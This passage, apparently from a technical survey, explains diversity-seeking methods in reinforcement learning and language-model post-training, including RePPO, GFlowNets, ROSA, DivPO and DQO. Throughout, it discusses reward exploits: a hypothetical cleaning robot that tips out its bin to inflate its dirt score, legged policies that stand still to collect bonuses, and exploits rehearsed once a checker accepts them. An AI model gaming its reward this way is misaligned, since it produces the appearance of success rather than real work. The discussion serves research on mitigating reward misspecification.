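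Instead of setting a hard floor, a method can weight behaviour by its quality, so that good behaviour dominates without an abrupt cut-off. Anakewat, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Learning Hierarchical Skill Policies with Offline Quality-Diversity Reinforcement Learning*, learn a set of skills from recorded data that includes failed attempts. They weight both the learning and the diversity term by $e^{A/\lambda}$, where $A$ estimates how much better a stretch of behaviour is than usual. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a stretch whose $A$ is lower by 1 counts about a seventh as much.

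None of these methods helps if the policies never discover an alternative. Braun and colleagues trained DOMiNO on four robot-arm tasks. In the button-pressing task, all five policies in a training run often used the same part of the arm, although that part varied between runs. Small changes to a policy couldn't turn one way of touching the button into another. Braun and colleagues therefore search for varied complete movements first and then train policies from them, which gave 1.5 times the diversity of the best other method at a similar return.

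They also tested a badly designed reward by greatly increasing the penalty for collisions. DOMiNO's policies then avoided the button, while those that started from the varied movements all pressed it. Here, diversity helped the search get past a misleading penalty. The solution still had the highest reward, so the result doesn't apply to rewards whose highest-scoring policy is an exploit.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose deriving diversity from uncertainty about the reward. Training draws a reward function at random from those that might be right, samples several actions, and scores the set by its best action. Suppose action A is right under one reward and action B under another, and both rewards are equally likely. With two samples, a policy that always picks A succeeds half the time, while one that picks each equally often succeeds 75% of the time, which is the maximum. A useless action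 C never helps, so the policy learns to avoid it. This method suits a flawed reward much better than a generic diversity bonus does, but like portfolio regret, it requires somebody to list the possible rewards.

### Populations that repel each other

Hedayatian and colleagues train a small population of separate networks with a method called RePPO. Each policy receives the task reward plus a bonus for moving its descriptor away from those of its neighbours. The bonus pushes policies apart more strongly when they are close together and score highly. It is derived from the soft quality-diversity objective that SQUAD maximises, and it does not impose a quality floor.

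Following that objective exactly turned out to be disastrous. It multiplies policy $k$'s task reward by

$$W_k = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i \ne k} \sqrt{f_i/f_k}\; e^{-\lVert b_k - b_i\rVert^2/\ell^2},$$

where $f$ is a policy's score, $b$ is its descriptor and $\ell$ sets how far the repulsion reaches. For four identical policies, $W_k$ is $1 - 3/2 = -0.5$, so training rewards each of them for doing worse. On a simulated humanoid, the best policy scored only 282 on average, against 8,336 when Hedayatian and colleagues fixed the weight at 1 and capped the strength of the repulsion. RePPO uses the second version.

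In the main humanoid experiment, RePPO's 32 policies had a Vendi score (the effective number of distinct behaviours) of 6.4, compared with 1.3 for 32 policies trained independently. The average return fell only from 6,744 to 6,130. On the half-cheetah, the average return fell by more than half, from 9,125 to 4,419, but the best policy's return fell by only about 6%. A user who needs every policy to be good would have to apply a floor afterwards. Hedayatian and colleagues did this in their evaluation by discarding policies with returns below 10% of the best.

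They raised this threshold to 25% for a four-legged robot, because policies could pass the lower one by standing still and collecting the bonus for staying upright. Many policies in the archives they compared with RePPO did this, and filled different cells by keeping different legs off the ground. These policies exploited both a weak reward and a weak descriptor.

RePPO can also improve the best policy. In the Atari game Seaquest, policies trained independently all patrolled near the sea floor, and the best policy in each run averaged 1,907 points. Repulsion pushed some policies into shallower water, and the average best score rose to 3,382. When Hedayatian and colleagues fine-tuned language models to solve mathematics problems, the models' answers differed clearly in presentation, such as added code or bullet points, but hardly in strategy, and accuracy fell by about one percentage point.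 Models that share a strategy offer little protection if a faulty method earns a high reward.

### Setting the floor

The usual way to set a floor is to train an ordinary agent first and allow a margin below its return. Kumar and colleagues tried margins of 10%, 20% and 30% and found 10% best, but only from a single run on the half-cheetah with one obstacle. SMERL's results were sensitive to the margin. It makes sense to compare a few margins, as with energy plans.

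If returns are negative, the margin should be an absolute amount, not a fraction of the best return. If the best return is −100, a floor set at 90 per cent of it would be −90, which no policy could meet.

The floor can also rise during training. Braun and colleagues base it on the highest return that any policy has achieved so far, so it never falls. This worked better than basing it on DOMiNO's original estimate, which fluctuates. They got worse results when they started with a high floor, taken from the best movement in their initial search, because the task reward dominated before the policies had diverged.

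When the floor is set relative to the best score, an exploit can raise it above the scores of all good solutions. During training, this can also change the good solutions. Under SMERL's gate, robots that clean properly but score below the new floor would lose their diversity bonus. Under DOMiNO's constraint, the weight on the dirt count would keep rising until these robots learned to tip out their bins too. Removing the first policy that used the exploit doesn't help if the floor never falls. A user who wants a fixed floor can base it on the score of an inspected solution.

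Another option is to put the constraint on diversity and maximise the reward. In *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information*, Fu, Du and colleagues (2023) train policies one at a time and require each to differ from all earlier ones by at least a set amount. They prove that, in principle, halving this amount is enough for this method to match the total reward of training all the policies together. In *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic*, Grillotti, Faldor and colleagues (2024) let the user request a behaviour, such as using one foot 10% of the time, and maximise the reward among policies that come close to it.

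These methods don't guarantee that every policy is good, but a policy that exploits the reward can't raise the quality floor for the others. As with an archive, this helps only if the chosen features distinguish the exploit from other behaviour.

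## Sampling solutions in proportion to reward

A *generative flow network*, or GFlowNet, needs only the reward, whereas MAP-Elites, SMERL and DOMiNO also need some measure of how solutions differ. A GFlowNet learns to sample candidates with probability proportional to their reward, so a molecule that scores 8 appears twice as often as one that scores 4. If many different molecules score well, a batch of samples will contain many of them.

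### Balancing the flow

Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*, introduced the method. A GFlowNet builds each object step by step, for example by attaching one fragment at a time to a molecule. Every possible step carries a *flow*, a positive number that behaves like water in a network of pipes. All the water enters at the empty object, and each finished object drains an amount equal to its reward. Everywhere in between, the flow in must equal the flow out:

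$$\sum_{s} F(s \to s') = R(s') + \sum_{s''} F(s' \to s'').$$

Here $F(s \to s')$ is the flow along the step from $s$ to $s'$, and the reward $R$ is zero for unfinished objects. To generate an object, the GFlowNet picks each step with probability proportional to its flow.

Suppose there are three finished objects, X, Y and Z, with rewards 2, 1 and 1. The first step leads either to P, which can become X or Y, or to Q, which can only become Z. P must carry a flow of 3 and Q a flow of 1, so the total is 4. The GFlowNet generates X with probability 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, Y with probability 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4, and Z with probability 1/4. These probabilities are proportional to the rewards.

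Suppose Q can also become Y. A method that treats each route as a separate object counts Y twice and generates X, Y and Z in the ratio 2 : 2 : 1. In a flow network, the flows into Y along its two routes must add up to 1, so the ratio stays at 2 : 1 : 1. The difference matters greatly for molecules, because an object made of ten parts that fit together in any order has over 3.6 million routes. Bengio and colleagues point out that methods that count each route separately, including some forms of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, can favour large molecules exponentially just because there are more ways to build them.

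In a realistic problem there are far too many objects to add up their rewards, so a neural network estimates the flows. Training generates some objects and, at each partial object along the way, compares the logarithm of the flow in with the logarithm of the flow out. It then adjusts the network to shrink the squared difference. The logarithms are necessary because flows near the start are enormously larger than flows near the end. If the differences all reach zero, the samples are exactly proportional to reward. A later version called *trajectory balance* checks a whole route to an object $x$ at once, by minimising

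$$\left(\log \frac{Z \prod_t P_F(s_t \mid s_{t-1})}{R(x) \prod_t P_B(s_{t-1} \mid s_t)}\right)^2,$$

where $Z$ is the network's estimate of the total reward, $P_F$ gives the probability of each step forwards and $P_B$ the probability of each step when tracing the route backwards. In the original tree, each object has only one route back, so $P_B$ is 1. The route to X gives 4 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 2, which matches its reward.

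### A cheap stand-in for laboratory tests

Drug discovery uses many proxy rewards. A *docking* simulation estimates how tightly a molecule binds to a target protein. It is an inexpensive substitute for tests on cells, which are themselves a substitute for trials in animals and people. Docking is still slow, so researchers often train a neural network to predict the docking score and use its predictions to guide the search.

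*Multi-Objective GFlowNets* (Jain, Raparthy and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons to send varied candidates to later tests. The learned model may be wrong about some regions of chemical space, and molecules that score the same in an early test may differ in their effect on patients. *Biological Sequence Design with GFlowNets* (2022) adds that if one candidate fails a later test, similar candidates are likely to fail too. This argument for variety assumes that molecules that look different also fail for different reasons.

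Bengio and colleagues tested their method on molecules that might bind to soluble epoxide hydrolase, a protein involved in heart and respiratory disease. The GFlowNet built each molecule from up to eight fragments in a library of 72, which allows up to $10^{16}$ partial and finished molecules. A neural network trained on the docking scores of 300,000 molecules supplied the reward, which was mostly between 0 and 10. The baselines included MARS, which repeatedly edits a molecule, and PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The table shows averages over three runs, after each method had generated a million molecules.

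| Method | Mean reward, top 10 | Mean reward, top 1,000 | Mean similarity, top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet | 8.45 | 8.17 | 0.44 |
| MARS | 8.31 | 7.64 | 0.59 |
| PPO | 8.25 | 7.82 | 0.62 |

A third baseline, which combined a generative model with Bayesian optimisation, produced only about a thousand molecules in the same computing time, with a mean reward of 5.31. The GFlowNet's clearest advantage was variety, as it found more than 1,500 distinct core structures with rewards above 8, while MARS found fewer than 100.

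The differences in reward mean less than they seem to, because the reward model's typical error was about 0.8 (its mean squared error was 0.6), several times the gap between the methods' top-ten scores. In its best run, the GFlowNet found 2,339 molecules scoring above 8. Only 39 of them were in the reward model's dataset, and the other 2,300 scores are predictions for molecules that nobody had docked. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Jain, Deleu and colleagues, 2023) also acknowledges that GFlowNets do not always find the highest-scoring candidates, because there is a trade-off between diversity and reward.

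### Did the varied batches do better later?

There is only weak evidence that sampling varied candidates helps when the reward is imperfect. In a second experiment, Bengio and colleagues started with only 2,000 docked molecules, then docked new ones in batches of 200 and retrained the reward model on the results. After 1,800 new molecules had been docked, the GFlowNet's ten best had a mean docking score of 8.83, against 8.27 for MARS, and its best hundred averaged 7.76, against 7.08. The GFlowNet's molecules were also more varied. Docking is more accurate than the reward model, but it is still a simulation, and there were only three runs. The GFlowNet had also beaten MARS on predicted reward in the first experiment, so it may just be a better optimiser. Isolating the effect of diversity would require laboratory tests of two batches with equal proxy rewards, one varied and one not.

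Jain and colleagues report a similar result for red fluorescent proteins, where a GFlowNet matched the best existing method with about half as many evaluations. These evaluations were also computed.

A later paper, *Synthesizable Molecular Generation via Soft-constrained GFlowNets with Rich Chemical Priors* (2026), compares several methods on the same protein and shows how a diverse set of molecules can share the same flaw. A GFlowNet that joins fragments had a high diversity of 0.82, but apparently none of its molecules counted as synthesisable. Its reward didn't include whether a chemist could make the molecule, and sampling in proportion to that reward didn't make up for the omission. With a GFlowNet trained with a soft constraint on synthesis, 94.5% of the molecules counted as synthesisable, and diversity was 0.76. *SyntheMol-RL*, a study on designing antibiotics, included an estimate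 of synthetic difficulty in its GFlowNet's reward and still filtered the output for molecules that were easy to make.

### One exploit among ten sound candidates

Suppose there are ten sound candidates with a proxy reward of 1 each, and one exploit with a proxy reward of 90. Each sample then has a 90% chance of being the exploit. This is still better than an optimiser that returns only the exploit, because a batch of 22 samples has a 90% chance of including a sound candidate. But most of the batch will be the exploit, and a user who takes a single sample will usually get it.

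Capping all rewards at 1 makes the eleven candidates equally likely, which reduces the exploit's share to 1/11, or about 9%. However, the GFlowNet then samples all candidates above the cap equally often, even if some are better than others. Like a fixed quality floor, the cap also requires a rough idea of what a sound solution should score.

Capping the reward doesn't help if the exploit comes in many versions. If there are a hundred versions, each capped at 1, and the other solutions have a total reward of 10, exploits make up 100 of every 110 samples. A cleaning robot could tip out its bin in any room and at any time, so there may be more ways to cheat than to clean properly. A MAP-Elites archive with a good descriptor would put all these versions in a few cells, but a GFlowNet has no descriptor and counts each one separately.

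Bengio and colleagues encountered a mild case when they rewarded logP, a measure of how readily a molecule dissolves in fatty substances rather than water. The GFlowNet quickly found molecules with values above 20, which they describe as biologically uninteresting. For comparison, ibuprofen's value is between 3.5 and 4. Capping the reward near the values of real drugs would have removed the incentive to go so high.

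### The exponent on the reward

A GFlowNet that samples in proportion to the raw reward may return mostly mediocre candidates, because they far outnumber the good ones. If a million molecules score 1 and ten score 8, the ten good ones get less than 0.01% of the samples. Users therefore raise the reward to a power $\beta$ and sample in proportion to $R(x)^\beta$. With $\beta = 10$, each good molecule has a weight of $8^{10}$, about 1.07 billion, and together the ten get more than 99.99% of the samples.

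Bengio and colleagues used an exponent of 10 for their main molecule results. Jain and colleagues tried values from 16 to 96 and found that a higher exponent gave better scores but less variety. Very high values also made training harder. They recommend tuning the exponent for each task.

A high exponent also magnifies errors in the reward. With $\beta = 10$, a molecule whose score is 10% too high gets 2.6 times as many samples as it should. In the example with one exploit, an exponent of only 2 raises the exploit's share from 90% to 99.9%. Capping the reward still works if the user does it before applying the exponent, since 1 to any power is 1.

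The trained network may not follow the chosen exponent exactly. Bengio and colleagues compared the learned flows with the rewards they should have matched and found that the flows rose more slowly, which suggests that the network underestimated the best molecules.

### When the sampler itself collapses

A GFlowNet is guaranteed to sample in proportion to reward only once it is fully trained, and training can get stuck. Many GFlowNets learn mainly from objects they generate themselves, so once they find one group of high-reward objects, they generate more of them and are less likely to find others. This is a form of *mode collapse*, in which training concentrates a model's output on a few answers even though others are as good.

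*Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (Malek, Sharma and Lahlou, 2025) demonstrates this with a row of 100 positions. At each position, the GFlowNet either stops and collects a reward or moves on. The first and last positions have a reward of 101, and the others have a reward of 1. A correct sampler would stop at the first position about a third of the time and at the last equally often. In practice, the GFlowNet soon found the reward at the first position and learned to stop there, which made long walks rarer. It typically needed about 190,000 attempts to find the last position. Adding some random steps didn't solve the problem.

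Earlier remedies include bonuses for visiting unfamiliar objects and a second GFlowNet that explores on behalf of the first. Malek and colleagues also train a second GFlowNet, but give it the reward

$$R_{\text{aux}} = R + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{main}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{main}}$ is the main network's training error on a route and $\lambda$ is a weight. The second network therefore seeks out objects whose flows the main network gets wrong, and the main network trains on samples from both.

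Malek and colleagues tested this on strings of brackets that have to balance. For strings of 40 brackets, 16,000 samples from an ordinary GFlowNet contained only 89 different valid strings, while their method produced 7,746. But for strings of 24, ordinary training found 15,309 and their method 7,770, so the extra network isn't always worth having. It also doubles the number of networks to train, although they suggest dropping it once the main network has found all the high-reward regions.

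### Several rewards in one network

If the designer can write down several objectives but not their relative importance, a single GFlowNet can learn to sample for any weighting. Jain and colleagues give the network a list of weights $\omega_i$ as an extra input and train it on

$$R(x \mid \omega) = \sum_i \omega_i R_i(x),$$

with new random weights each time. Afterwards, a chemist can ask for molecules that put 70% of the weight on binding and 30% on ease of synthesis, then change the weights without retraining. For each weighting, the network returns a varied batch, whereas a standard multi-objective method may return only one candidate for each trade-off.

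On the fragment task with four objectives, this method had an average reward of 0.89 and a diversity of 0.75, against 0.76 and 0.48 for the best reinforcement-learning baseline. On designing short DNA strands, a reinforcement-learning method covered the trade-offs better, scoring 0.63 against 0.52, because it repeated the letters GC, which worked for most lengths. Jain and colleagues conclude that GFlowNets offer little when the reward has a single peak. The repetitive strands would be the right answer if the objectives were complete, but a user might prefer the more varied set if the objectives were proxies for something else.

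### Training on a distribution of rewards

A GFlowNet with adjustable weights leaves the choice of weights to the user. ROSA (Randomized Objectives, Set Actions), the June 2026 method by which GX-Chen and colleagues derive diversity from uncertainty about the reward, instead trains one policy for all the rewards that might be right. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{Y_1,\dots,Y_n \sim \pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \rho}\Big[\max_{1 \le i \le n} R(Y_i)\Big],$$

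where $\rho$ gives the probability of each reward function and $Y_1,\dots,Y_n$ are $n$ answers drawn independently from the policy $\pi$. The maximum has to come before the average over rewards. Averaging the rewards first would produce a single reward function, and some single answer would always be optimal for it.

When each reward function accepts a different answer and all are equally likely, the best policy gives every accepted answer the same probability, for any number of samples $n \geq 2$. When some reward functions are more likely than others, the best policy depends on $n$. Suppose three reward functions have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. By GX-Chen and colleagues' formula, a policy trained with two or three samples never gives the answer accepted by the least likely reward function. With four samples, it gives that answer about 11% of the time. A user who wants protection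 against an unlikely reward function therefore has to train with enough samples, and then check about that many samples from the trained policy.

The toy task has two conflicting rewards. A small network takes three whole numbers and produces five more. One reward is +1 if the new numbers all have the same parity (odd or even) as the last number in the prompt, −1 if they all have the opposite parity, and 0 if they are mixed. The other reward is its negative. The average reward is always zero, so the network learns nothing from ordinary training, and multiplying the reward by a diversity score doesn't help. With ROSA, the network learns to produce both kinds of consistent answer. A single sample satisfies a given reward about half the time, and several samples usually include one that does.

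GX-Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, on mathematics problems with eight simulated judges. Each judge rewarded a particular final answer, but only six, three or one of the eight rewarded the correct one, and the model wasn't told which. ROSA was less affected by the wrong judges than ordinary training was. It also beat two cautious methods, one of which uses the lowest of the eight rewards. That method is poorly suited to this test because no answer can satisfy both a correct judge and a wrong one, so the lowest reward is always zero.

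Models trained with ROSA were also more likely to solve unseen problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, at least once in several attempts. This is encouraging evidence that hedging over rewards can help on new tasks, though it comes from one small model. The improvement is also only useful if somebody can recognise the correct attempt. Another option for language-model reasoning is to match a whole distribution of good answers, as GFlowNets do.

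### Diversity from doubt and diversity as a goal

A diversity bonus rewards variety even when everyone agrees on the best answer. An entropy bonus also gives every answer some probability, even the very bad ones. ROSA's variety depends on disagreement between the possible rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues illustrated this with six reward functions that agreed in some situations and conflicted in others. ROSA covered the answers that each reward favoured. Ordinary training with a small entropy bonus followed the rewards with the most weight, and a large bonus added many answers that were bad under all six.

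Suppose a designer is 90% confident in the dirt count, which gives a bin-tipping robot 150 and an honest one 100. The other 10% goes to a reward for dirt actually removed from the house, which gives the bin-tipping robot 0 and the honest one 100. The weighted average of the two rewards is 135 for tipping and 100 for honest cleaning, so ordinary training produces a robot that always tips the bin. If $p$ is the probability of honest cleaning, ROSA with two samples maximises $135 + 20p - 55p^2$, which gives $p \approx 0.18$. A modest doubt about the reward is therefore enough to keep some honest cleaning in the policy, although $p$ would be zero if the designer never thought of the second reward.

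A GFlowNet trained on the dirt count alone would clean honestly 40% of the time, because honest cleaning scores 100 out of a total of 250, and this would happen even if nobody suspected a flaw. However, that share depends only on the scores, not on how likely the reward is to be wrong. ROSA is also sensitive to the scores. If tipping scored 900 instead of 150, ROSA's share of honest cleaning would fall from 18% to about 1%. A designer who uses either method should therefore limit how large any one reward can be, either with a cap or with the right-or-wrong scores that GX-Chen and colleagues used for mathematics.

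## Keeping several good answers in language-model training

A language model is also a policy that builds an answer a fragment of a word at a time. Developers first train it to predict existing text, which leaves it with many ways to answer an open question. They then adjust it in *post-training*, which makes its answers more useful but usually less varied. In an example from *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B names *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times it is asked for a well-received book that often appears on lists of top books.

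### Why training on a reward narrows the answers

Post-training on a reward often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the original model's probability of giving answer $y$, and $r(y)$ is the answer's reward, training looks for the probabilities $\pi(y)$ that maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The second sum is the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the new probabilities are from the old ones, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. The probabilities must add up to one, so add a multiplier $\lambda$ for that constraint and set the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

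$$r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - \beta - \lambda = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the original model gives two answers equally often, one scores 0.5 more than the other, and $\beta$ is 0.1. After training, the higher-scoring answer is $e^{0.5/0.1} = e^5 \approx 148$ times as likely as the other, and ten samples have only about a 7% chance of including the lower-scoring one. If the extra 0.5 comes from a flaw in the reward, training favours the answer that exploits the flaw by the same factor.

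When two answers have equal rewards, the exponential factors cancel and the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change. A model that was nine times as likely to give one answer as the other before training is still nine times as likely to do so at the optimum, so the penalty preserves existing imbalances as well as variety.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove that every answer the original model could give keeps a nonzero probability, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. This conclusion holds only if collapse means a probability of exactly zero. With a reward gap of 1, the odds against the lower-scoring answer are about 22,000 to 1, so users would almost never see it. A larger $\beta$ would keep more variety, but also more of the original model's bad answers.

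*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the training target itself causes the collapse. With a weak penalty and equal rewards for all correct answers, the target distribution is usually already concentrated, so a better optimiser would only reach it sooner. The paper's method, MARA, rescales the rewards so that the target gives substantial probability to every high-reward region. In the 9-to-1 example, an extra reward of $\beta \log 9 \approx 0.22$ for the rarer answer would make the two equally likely.

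### How a common answer crowds out a rare one

Some developers leave the penalty out, and then nothing holds the 9-to-1 ratio in place. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a simplified model that chooses directly among finished answers. Let $p_i$ be the probability of answer $i$, and let its advantage $a_i$ be its reward minus the average reward. During training,

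$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j.$$

Suppose a model gives a common correct answer 45% of the time, a rare correct answer 5% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, so the average reward is 0.5 and both correct answers have an advantage of 0.5. Each answer's expected contribution to the update is its probability times its advantage, which is 0.225 for the common answer and 0.025 for the rare one. The gap between their probabilities therefore widens, even though their rewards are equal, because the model samples the common answer more often.

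Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable, which is a little strong. The drift slows as wrong answers disappear, because the advantages shrink, and it stops if all answers earn the same reward. But nothing in the equation restores the rare answer's lost probability.

*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) found that training on correctness made models' correct solutions less varied in 14 of 15 comparisons, across five kinds of problem and three training methods. Each problem had several correct solutions that a program could tell apart, such as different ways to colour a network so that neighbouring points differ. Before this training, a model with three billion parameters solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way; afterwards, it did so for as few as 22. Large commercial models already showed very little variety.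 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, attempted each of 128 harder colouring problems eight times and was right every time, but found only 1.16 different colourings per problem on average.

To preserve several good answers, Sinha and colleagues modify GRPO, a common training method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They divide each answer's reward by the fraction of the group that gives the same answer. If six of eight answers are A and two are B, each earning a reward of 1, the adjusted rewards are 1.33 for A and 4 for B. Training reaches equilibrium when each answer's probability is proportional to its reward, as in a GFlowNet. On a small grid with several equally good regions, this method found all of them, while ordinary GRPO settled on one. But an exploit that appears once in a group of eight has its reward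 multiplied by eight, so the method is risky when the reward is least reliable on unusual answers.

d'Aliberti and colleagues instead store one example of every distinct correct solution that the model finds, and train on all the stored examples equally often. A solution then survives even if the model stops producing it. For a model with half a billion parameters, this raised the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts by 90%, relative to ordinary training, and nearly doubled the effective number of different solutions. The store depends entirely on the checking program, however. If the program accepts an exploit once, training will keep rehearsing it.

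### Where post-training loses diversity

Training on a reward is only one stage of post-training, and it may not be where most of the diversity is lost. In 2023, Kirk and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback helped models generalise to new kinds of input better than imitating example answers did, but made their answers less varied. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, investigated which stage causes the loss. They used Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers publish a copy after each stage, and sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks.

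The usual training stages are imitation of example answers, training on preference pairs (a better and a worse answer to the same prompt), and reinforcement learning. The table shows how each stage changed the average difference in meaning between answers, as a percentage of the original model's diversity.

| Version | Imitation | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
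| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think model lost most of its diversity by imitating examples from two other models, before training used any reward. The Instruct model started from Think after this imitation stage and recovered some of the diversity by imitating a wider range of sources. For these models, a diversity bonus in the last stage would come too late to prevent most of the loss, so starting with example answers from many sources would make more sense.

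RL-Zero's 93% makes it look more attractive than it is. Its variants solved 50–61% of a set of school mathematics problems at the first attempt, while Think solved 93%, so part of their variety was different mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured diversity among correct answers only. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss of diversity remained, which means the models' correct answers had also become less varied. On one set of programming problems, less than 10% remained, so most of the apparent loss was the removal of wrong programs.

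Varied wording can hide a loss of variety in meaning. When Think wrote stories, measured vocabulary diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Turning off its written reasoning didn't restore the lost variety. Agreement among answers can also mislead. On questions designed to catch popular misconceptions, taking the majority of 16 answers did worse than taking a single answer, because the models had converged on the misconception.

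### Rewarding rare and different answers

DivPO, which Lanchantin and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes which answers form the preference pairs. The trainer samples several answers to a prompt and splits them into high-scoring and low-scoring ones. *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes the preferred answer in each pair as the most unusual of the high scorers, and the rejected one as the least unusual of the low scorers. If three good answers recommend Tokyo and one recommends Krakow, the model learns to prefer the Krakow answer to a poor answer about Tokyo.

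DivPO is simple and needs no reinforcement learning. But it favours unusual answers with high scores, and a learned reward is most likely to be wrong about those answers. Chen and colleagues also object that it measures rarity by surface features, such as an answer's probability or word count.

DARLING, another 2025 method, multiplies a quality score by a diversity score. If quality is either 0 or 1, a wrong answer scores zero however unusual it is. With graded quality scores, a worse answer can still score higher overall if it is different enough. *Forty Shades of Blue* reports that training Qwen3-8B with DARLING on the paper's own mixture of prompts reduced the model's average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 62.9% to 57.9%. With DARLING's original recipe, accuracy was almost unchanged at 62.7%. These figures come from a competing method's developers.

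Chen and colleagues score the whole group of answers at once. Their method, DQO, turns each answer into an embedding of length 1 and puts the similarities between all pairs into a matrix $L$. It then maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} r(y_i) + \alpha\log\det L,$$

less the usual penalty for leaving the original model. The determinant is the squared volume of the shape that the embeddings span. For two answers with similarity $s$ it is $1 - s^2$, so it is 1 if they are unrelated and 0 if they are identical. With more answers, a single pair of duplicates makes it 0, however different the others are.

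Using the determinant avoids a weakness of mean pairwise distance, which can be high even when the answers form a few tight clusters. Chen and colleagues asked models to recommend a city 100 times. After ordinary training, the model named Tokyo 97 times and New York 3 times. With a bonus for mean pairwise distance, it named four cities, and New Orleans and Asheville made up 85 of the answers. With the determinant, it named eleven cities, although Budapest still made up 45 of the answers.

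DQO adds 1 to each diagonal entry of $L$ because the logarithm of a determinant near zero is a large negative number that would outweigh the reward. For a pair of answers, the determinant then ranges only from 3 (identical) to 4 (unrelated). When Chen and colleagues reduced the added value from 1 to 0.1 on an instruction-following task, variety rose sharply and the average quality score fell from 6.56 to 3.44.

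### Matching a target distribution

FlowRL applies the GFlowNet idea to language models, training them to give answers with probability proportional to $e^{r/T}$, where $r$ is the reward and the temperature $T$ controls how strongly high rewards dominate. Measuring how far the model is from this target is difficult. The *reverse* KL divergence averages over the model's own answers, so a good answer that the model never gives adds nothing to it. The *forward* KL divergence averages over the target's answers and heavily penalises such an omission, but computing it requires samples from the target, which are unavailable.

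Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, blame the reverse form, which FlowRL still uses, for mode collapse. Their method, DMPO, approximates the forward form within each group of $G$ sampled answers. It computes target shares $p_i$ from the rewards and compares them with the model's relative preferences $q_i$, adjusted for answer length:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/T}}, \qquad \text{loss} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2.$$

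Suppose four answers earn 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, and $T = 1$. Their target shares are 34%, 34%, 20% and 12%. The two best answers get equal shares even if the model previously gave one of them nine times the probability of the other. The answer that earns 0 still gets 12%, so DMPO adds this loss to ordinary GRPO training, which makes bad answers less likely. The loss can't raise the probability of a good answer that never appears in a group, and it counts ten wordings of one idea as ten answers.

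Li and colleagues tested DMPO on optimisation problems shown as pictures, such as finding a short route through several cities. They scored each valid answer against a good conventional solver's result and gave invalid answers zero. DMPO averaged 43.1%, compared with 38.9% for FlowRL and 38.4% for GRPO. Distribution matching without the GRPO part scored 38.5%, so the gain came from combining the two.

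GX-Chen and colleagues dispute the diagnosis. They report in their summary that neither form of KL works when used naively, but both work once the rewards are rescaled. The earlier example supports them, because if the target favours one answer 148 to 1, a model that matches it perfectly will have almost no variety. DMPO may work well partly because its temperature is high enough to keep the target from favouring one answer so strongly.

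### Numbered modes with a quality gate

These methods all make one model vary its answers at random. MoDA, the September 2026 method in *Forty Shades of Blue*, instead teaches the model six numbered *modes*. The instruction "You are role 3" selects the third mode, much as the code $z$ selects a policy in DIAYN and SMERL. The numbers have no meaning at first, and training rewards the model for answering differently in each mode. A user who wants one ordinary answer leaves out the role instruction.

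For each prompt, every mode produces an answer, and answer $i$ earns

$$r_i = \lambda_q\,\mu\tanh\!\Big(\frac{s_i-\tau}{\sigma}\Big) + \lambda_d\, g_i\, d_i + \text{penalties}.$$

Here $s_i$ is the score from a learned reward model, and $\tau$ is a quality floor. Because $\tanh$ levels off at 1, a very high score adds little more reward than a good one, and $\sigma$ controls how quickly it does so. The weights are $\mu$, $\lambda_q$ and $\lambda_d$. The gate $g_i$ is 1 if the answer reaches the floor and 0 otherwise, and $d_i$ is the distance in meaning to the most similar of the other five answers. The penalties are for excessive length, switching language and bad formatting.

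The floor depends on the prompt. Before training starts, the original model answers each prompt five times, and the floor is

$$\tau = s_{\min} + c\,(s_{\max} - \bar{s}),$$

where $s_{\min}$, $\bar s$ and $s_{\max}$ are the lowest, average and highest of the five scores. If these are 2, 5 and 8, and $c$ is 0.5, the floor is 3.5. An answer can therefore earn the diversity bonus while scoring below the original model's average. On the other hand, the floor never moves during training, so an exploit that the model discovers later can't raise it and disqualify good answers, as can happen with SMERL and DOMiNO.

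The table compares MoDA with DivPO on Qwen3-8B with written reasoning turned off. Diversity is the average distance in meaning between answers.

| Measure | Original model | DivPO | MoDA |
|---|---|---|---|
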